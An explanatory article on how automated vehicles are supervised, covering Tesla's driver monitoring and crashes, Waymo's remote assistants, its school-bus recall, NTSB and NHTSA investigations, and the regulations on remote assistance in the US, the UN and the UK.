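Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked patrol car on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California. According to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*, police had closed four lanes with flares and cones, and the Tesla drove into the closed section at freeway speed. Both officers in the patrol car were seriously injured. The Tesla's 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged.

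In June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a woman inside. *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the driver claimed to have been using driver assistance, while a Tesla vice president said the driver had pressed the accelerator. Investigators had confirmed neither account. According to Digital Trends, they had not independently confirmed that Full Self-Driving (FSD) was active, but the car's logs could show what the system was doing. The logs matter because a driver has an obvious reason to blame the car, and the manufacturer has a reason to blame the driver.

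If the Fairfield driver's account is correct, the driving system failed to respond to the closure and the driver monitor failed to wake him or stop the car in time. Tesla's main driver monitor is a cabin camera that tracks the face and eyes. Digital Trends reports that, according to the owner's manual, this monitoring doesn't activate if something covers the camera, the lighting is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. A covered lens or poor lighting can therefore impair both the camera that monitors the driver and the cameras that face the road.

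NBC News found 43 videos of people who appear to be asleep at the wheel of Teslas with driver assistance engaged, 17 of them published in 2026, according to Tesla Mag (2026). The videos can't show how common this is, because nobody knows how many sleeping drivers go unfilmed, and some people may only be pretending. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress, cited the videos in a letter to the US transport secretary in September. He also objected to the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD", which Tesla introduced with a 2025 software update. The message recommends FSD, which needs an alert supervisor, to a driver whom the car has just identified as drowsy.

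### Remote assistants and their workload

A driverless vehicle has no supervisor on board, but it can request advice from a remote assistant. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. They respond to requests rather than monitoring vehicles continuously, and the driving system can accept or reject their advice.

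At Waymo, only a US-based team that handles crashes and other safety incidents can move a stopped vehicle, as The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports. Tesla gives its staff more control. They can drive a vehicle remotely at up to 10 mph, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey.

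The senator's office asked seven companies how often their assistants intervene, and none would answer. Waymo's staffing figures allow only a rough estimate. Seventy assistants on duty at all times work a total of 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet gives more than 400,000 rides a week. Even if the assistants never paused, they would have less than two minutes per ride. This supports Waymo's claim that the software does nearly all the driving. But if each request took 30 seconds to answer, the same staff could handle more than three per ride, so the figures don't show whether the vehicles need help several times per trip or hardly ever.

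Aurora (2026), a developer of driverless trucks, told the senator only that the frequency "varies". Another developer, May Mobility, withheld its figures, arguing that comparisons could be misleading because its technology changes quickly and companies don't use a standard measure. This is a fair objection to ranking companies by the number of requests, but a regulator could define a common measure.

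Companies were more willing to disclose network delay. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from its centres abroad, where about half of its assistants work. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds, with a worst case of 500. According to the senator's report, a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no research has established a limit for remote assistance.

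When a stationary vehicle requests help, a delay of a tenth of a second hardly matters. The wait for a person to become free and study the scene is usually more important, and it can grow quickly. Suppose 70 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. At 100 requests a minute, most vehicles get prompt help. At 200 a minute, the backlog grows by 60 every minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits more than four minutes.

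Something similar happened during the San Francisco power cut. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, so the nearly 1,600 long stops average almost two per vehicle. In more than 96% of cases the vehicle later continued by itself, and some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The vehicles had no notable problems at first, but at about 5 pm requests rose far above the usual number, and Waymo suspended its service 55 minutes later. It has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so staff should recognise the next surge earlier.

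Aurora's trucks are meant to carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if no human assistant responds. This helps when the connection is lost or the team of assistants is overloaded, provided the truck can judge for itself where it is safe to stop.

### Errors that the vehicle doesn't notice

An assistant who waits for a call can correct an error only if the vehicle notices that it needs help and the assistant then gives the right answer:

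Share of errors corrected = share the vehicle notices × share the assistant answers correctly

Suppose a fleet's vehicles make 100 dangerous errors and detect 80 of them in time to request help, and human assistants give the right answer in 95% of those cases. The assistants correct 76 errors. Perfect assistants would correct only 4 more, because the other 20 errors never reach them. If the vehicles detected 95 errors instead of 80, the same assistants would correct about 90.

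The company could make the vehicles call more often, but many of the extra calls would be false alarms and would lengthen the queue. It could also have people watch the vehicles continuously. These observers might catch errors without a call, but their attention would decline as drivers' attention does, and they would also have a network delay and probably a poorer view of the road than drivers have.

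Staff can also step in after a crash, even if the driving system hasn't requested advice. After a Waymo vehicle hit a student in Santa Monica, a remote assistant in Michigan called the emergency number and later directed the vehicle to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The vehicle had braked before the impact without the assistant's help, and the student reported minor injuries.

### Waymo's school-bus recall

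The vehicles in Waymo's school-bus recall of December 2025 apparently didn't detect that they were driving on too early. In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo traced the error to a software release of 20 August that changed how the vehicles predicted other road users' behaviour. The vehicles were programmed to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, some wrongly calculated that they were blocking the bus, so they drove on.

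A check on the cameras or the list of objects could have passed, because the error was in the vehicle's predictions. The vehicle would also probably not have called an assistant if its software had selected driving on as the solution.

Company staff found the problem by monitoring the fleet. They identified an event on 22 September in which a vehicle slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo determined only later that this was the first known event of its kind. In October, engineers investigated a rise in the rate at which vehicles were passing buses and traced it to the new software. Waymo decided on 30 October to release a correction and installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 citations for this behaviour but no collisions.

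The correction therefore reached the first vehicles 44 days after the first known event and the last ones after 56 days. This is faster than a recall that requires a workshop visit, but too slow to protect a child crossing in front of the bus in September. Fleet review can show that early starts beside buses are becoming more frequent, which indicates a software fault even though each one may look like an isolated mistake. One correction can then prevent the same mistake in thousands of vehicles.

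Reviewers can also draw on sources outside the vehicle. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) describes a field safety programme that collects concerns from employees, riders and the public. A passenger or a bus driver may report a violation that the vehicle recorded as normal driving.

### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, after the correction, an empty Waymo vehicle in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children and had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the vehicle sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus.

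The vehicle stopped correctly, recognised its uncertainty and called a person, so its self-diagnosis worked up to that point. The person's answer then led it to pass the bus illegally. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, which shows that ordinary drivers make the same mistake, but this hardly excuses a system designed to be safer than they are.

All the companies that Senator Markey questioned claimed that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. This is plausible if an assistant tells a vehicle to drive through an obstacle that its lidar detects, but less plausible if the vehicle requests help because it can't determine whether a bus's signals are on. In that case, it lacks the information it would need to reject a wrong answer. A safer design might require a second assistant to confirm any answer that lets the vehicle pass a possible school bus, although this would add to the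 assistants' workload.

Markey's office asked whether a slow connection or the lack of a US driving licence contributed to the error. Neither seems likely. A typical delay of 150 milliseconds is short compared with the time a bus needs to load children, and the assistant was in Michigan, while the Waymo assistants without US licences work abroad. The NTSB hasn't published what the assistant saw or why the answer was wrong.

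The NTSB is also investigating an incident on 14 January and, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026), another on 25 March. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman argues that the December recall did not fully fix the problem. The later incidents support him if the aim was to stop Waymo vehicles from passing school buses, but they don't necessarily show that the software correction failed, since the violation on 12 January followed a human error.

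### Investigators outside the company

NHTSA learned about the school-bus problem from the news. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists a single media report, about a bus in Atlanta on 22 September, as the basis for the investigation NHTSA opened on 17 October. Waymo decided to release its correction 13 days later, but its chronology doesn't mention the investigation, so it is unclear whether the investigation influenced the decision.

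Outside investigators can act without an onboard alarm, demand documents, and question the company's explanation. But they usually start after something has gone wrong, and much of their evidence comes from the company. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings took 17 months to reach its second stage. Nearly all of the 55 documents in the public file were completely redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. NHTSA could read more than the public, but outside experts had little to check.

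Crash reports also leave questions open. On 22 August 2026, a Tesla crossed the median of a road in Vineland, New Jersey, and hit another car, killing its driver. UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash* (2026) reports that Tesla confirmed only that driver assistance had been engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the collision. The Tesla's driver may have taken over before the car left its lane. Tesla withheld the software version and its description of the crash as confidential.

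Tesla's own safety statistics use a window of 5 seconds before a crash, compared with NHTSA's 30 seconds, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. If a driver switches FSD off 10 seconds before a crash, the crash falls inside NHTSA's window but outside Tesla's. Because the longer window can include crashes that the driver caused alone, and the shorter one can leave out crashes in which the driver took over from a failing system too late, neither can replace a record of who was controlling the car at each moment.

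### Do driverless systems do better without a supervisor?

Developers of driverless vehicles argue that a tested system can be safer than one that relies on a person to watch it. The takeover studies and the Tempe crash support part of this argument, because they show how unreliable a person can be after long periods with nothing to do. Waymo can also cite its crash record, but that record doesn't show how the same vehicles would perform with an attentive specialist at the wheel, or how they compare with supervised systems on the same roads.

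Remote assistants and fleet reviewers contributed to the cars' driving record, so the record is good evidence that a car can operate without someone in the driver's seat under the conditions tested, but weaker evidence that it can operate without any human help.

Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, is more concerned with rare events that affect many vehicles at once. In Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*, he attributes the stalls to an "operational management failure" in handling a surge of requests. A good average crash rate wouldn't have revealed this weakness. He argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require proof that robotaxis can cope with an earthquake.

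Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former NHTSA adviser, has called for regulation of remote assistance. She has also argued that automation moves some human error from the driver to the people who write the software, rather than eliminating it. The school-bus recall fits her argument well, because a change by Waymo's programmers affected thousands of vehicles rather than the single vehicle a driver's misunderstanding would have affected.

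Both sides could be right about the risks they emphasise, since driverless cars may prevent many ordinary crashes and still fail at the same time in an emergency. In practice, they disagree mostly about how much evidence a company should have to provide before it expands, and how much of that evidence the public should see. The critics have the better case on public disclosure. Unless companies publish how often vehicles request help and how often the answers are wrong, outsiders can't tell how much of the safety comes from the vehicle and how much from the people who assist it.

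### What the rules require

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance, so companies running driverless services face no national limit on vehicles per assistant, response time or how often assistants give wrong answers. Federal vehicle standards also don't limit the share of faults that an automated driving system's monitors may miss. Instead, companies must report certain crashes and recall vehicles with safety defects. Markey (2026) called for federal oversight of remote assistance in a March letter to NHTSA.

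States can add their own rules. California requires a communication link between a driverless vehicle and a remote operator, and its utilities regulator collects data on stops of at least two minutes in which a vehicle can't proceed without outside help. Waymo normally treats these data as confidential but voluntarily released the figures for the power cut. It also objects that the count can include stops in which an assistant helped but the vehicle didn't need the help.

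UN rules, which apply in many countries outside the United States, are more specific about both drivers and the systems that monitor them. According to Tesla Mag, Regulation 171, which covers Level 2 systems, requires the car to monitor the driver's engagement through hand movements, gaze and head position, and to respond to inattention with escalating visual, audible and tactile alerts. The Dutch vehicle authority approved a version of Tesla's FSD under this regulation in April 2026.

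Regulation 157, for Level 3 lane-keeping systems, requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over. The system must also test itself for failures and confirm its performance throughout the drive, for example by checking that a sensor has detected an object at its declared range at least once since the car started. This is more demanding than a heartbeat check, but a sensor that passes it in clear weather could still miss a pedestrian later in the drive.

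The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorised vehicles to drive safely and legally without human monitoring, and aims for them to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Some vehicles will have a "user-in-charge", who must be ready to take over when asked but generally isn't liable for how the car drives itself. Vehicles without a user-in-charge need a licensed operator. The act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

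Under the act, a vehicle travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A company can still employ remote assistants to answer questions, but it can't get authorisation for a vehicle that relies on somebody to watch the road and correct its mistakes.
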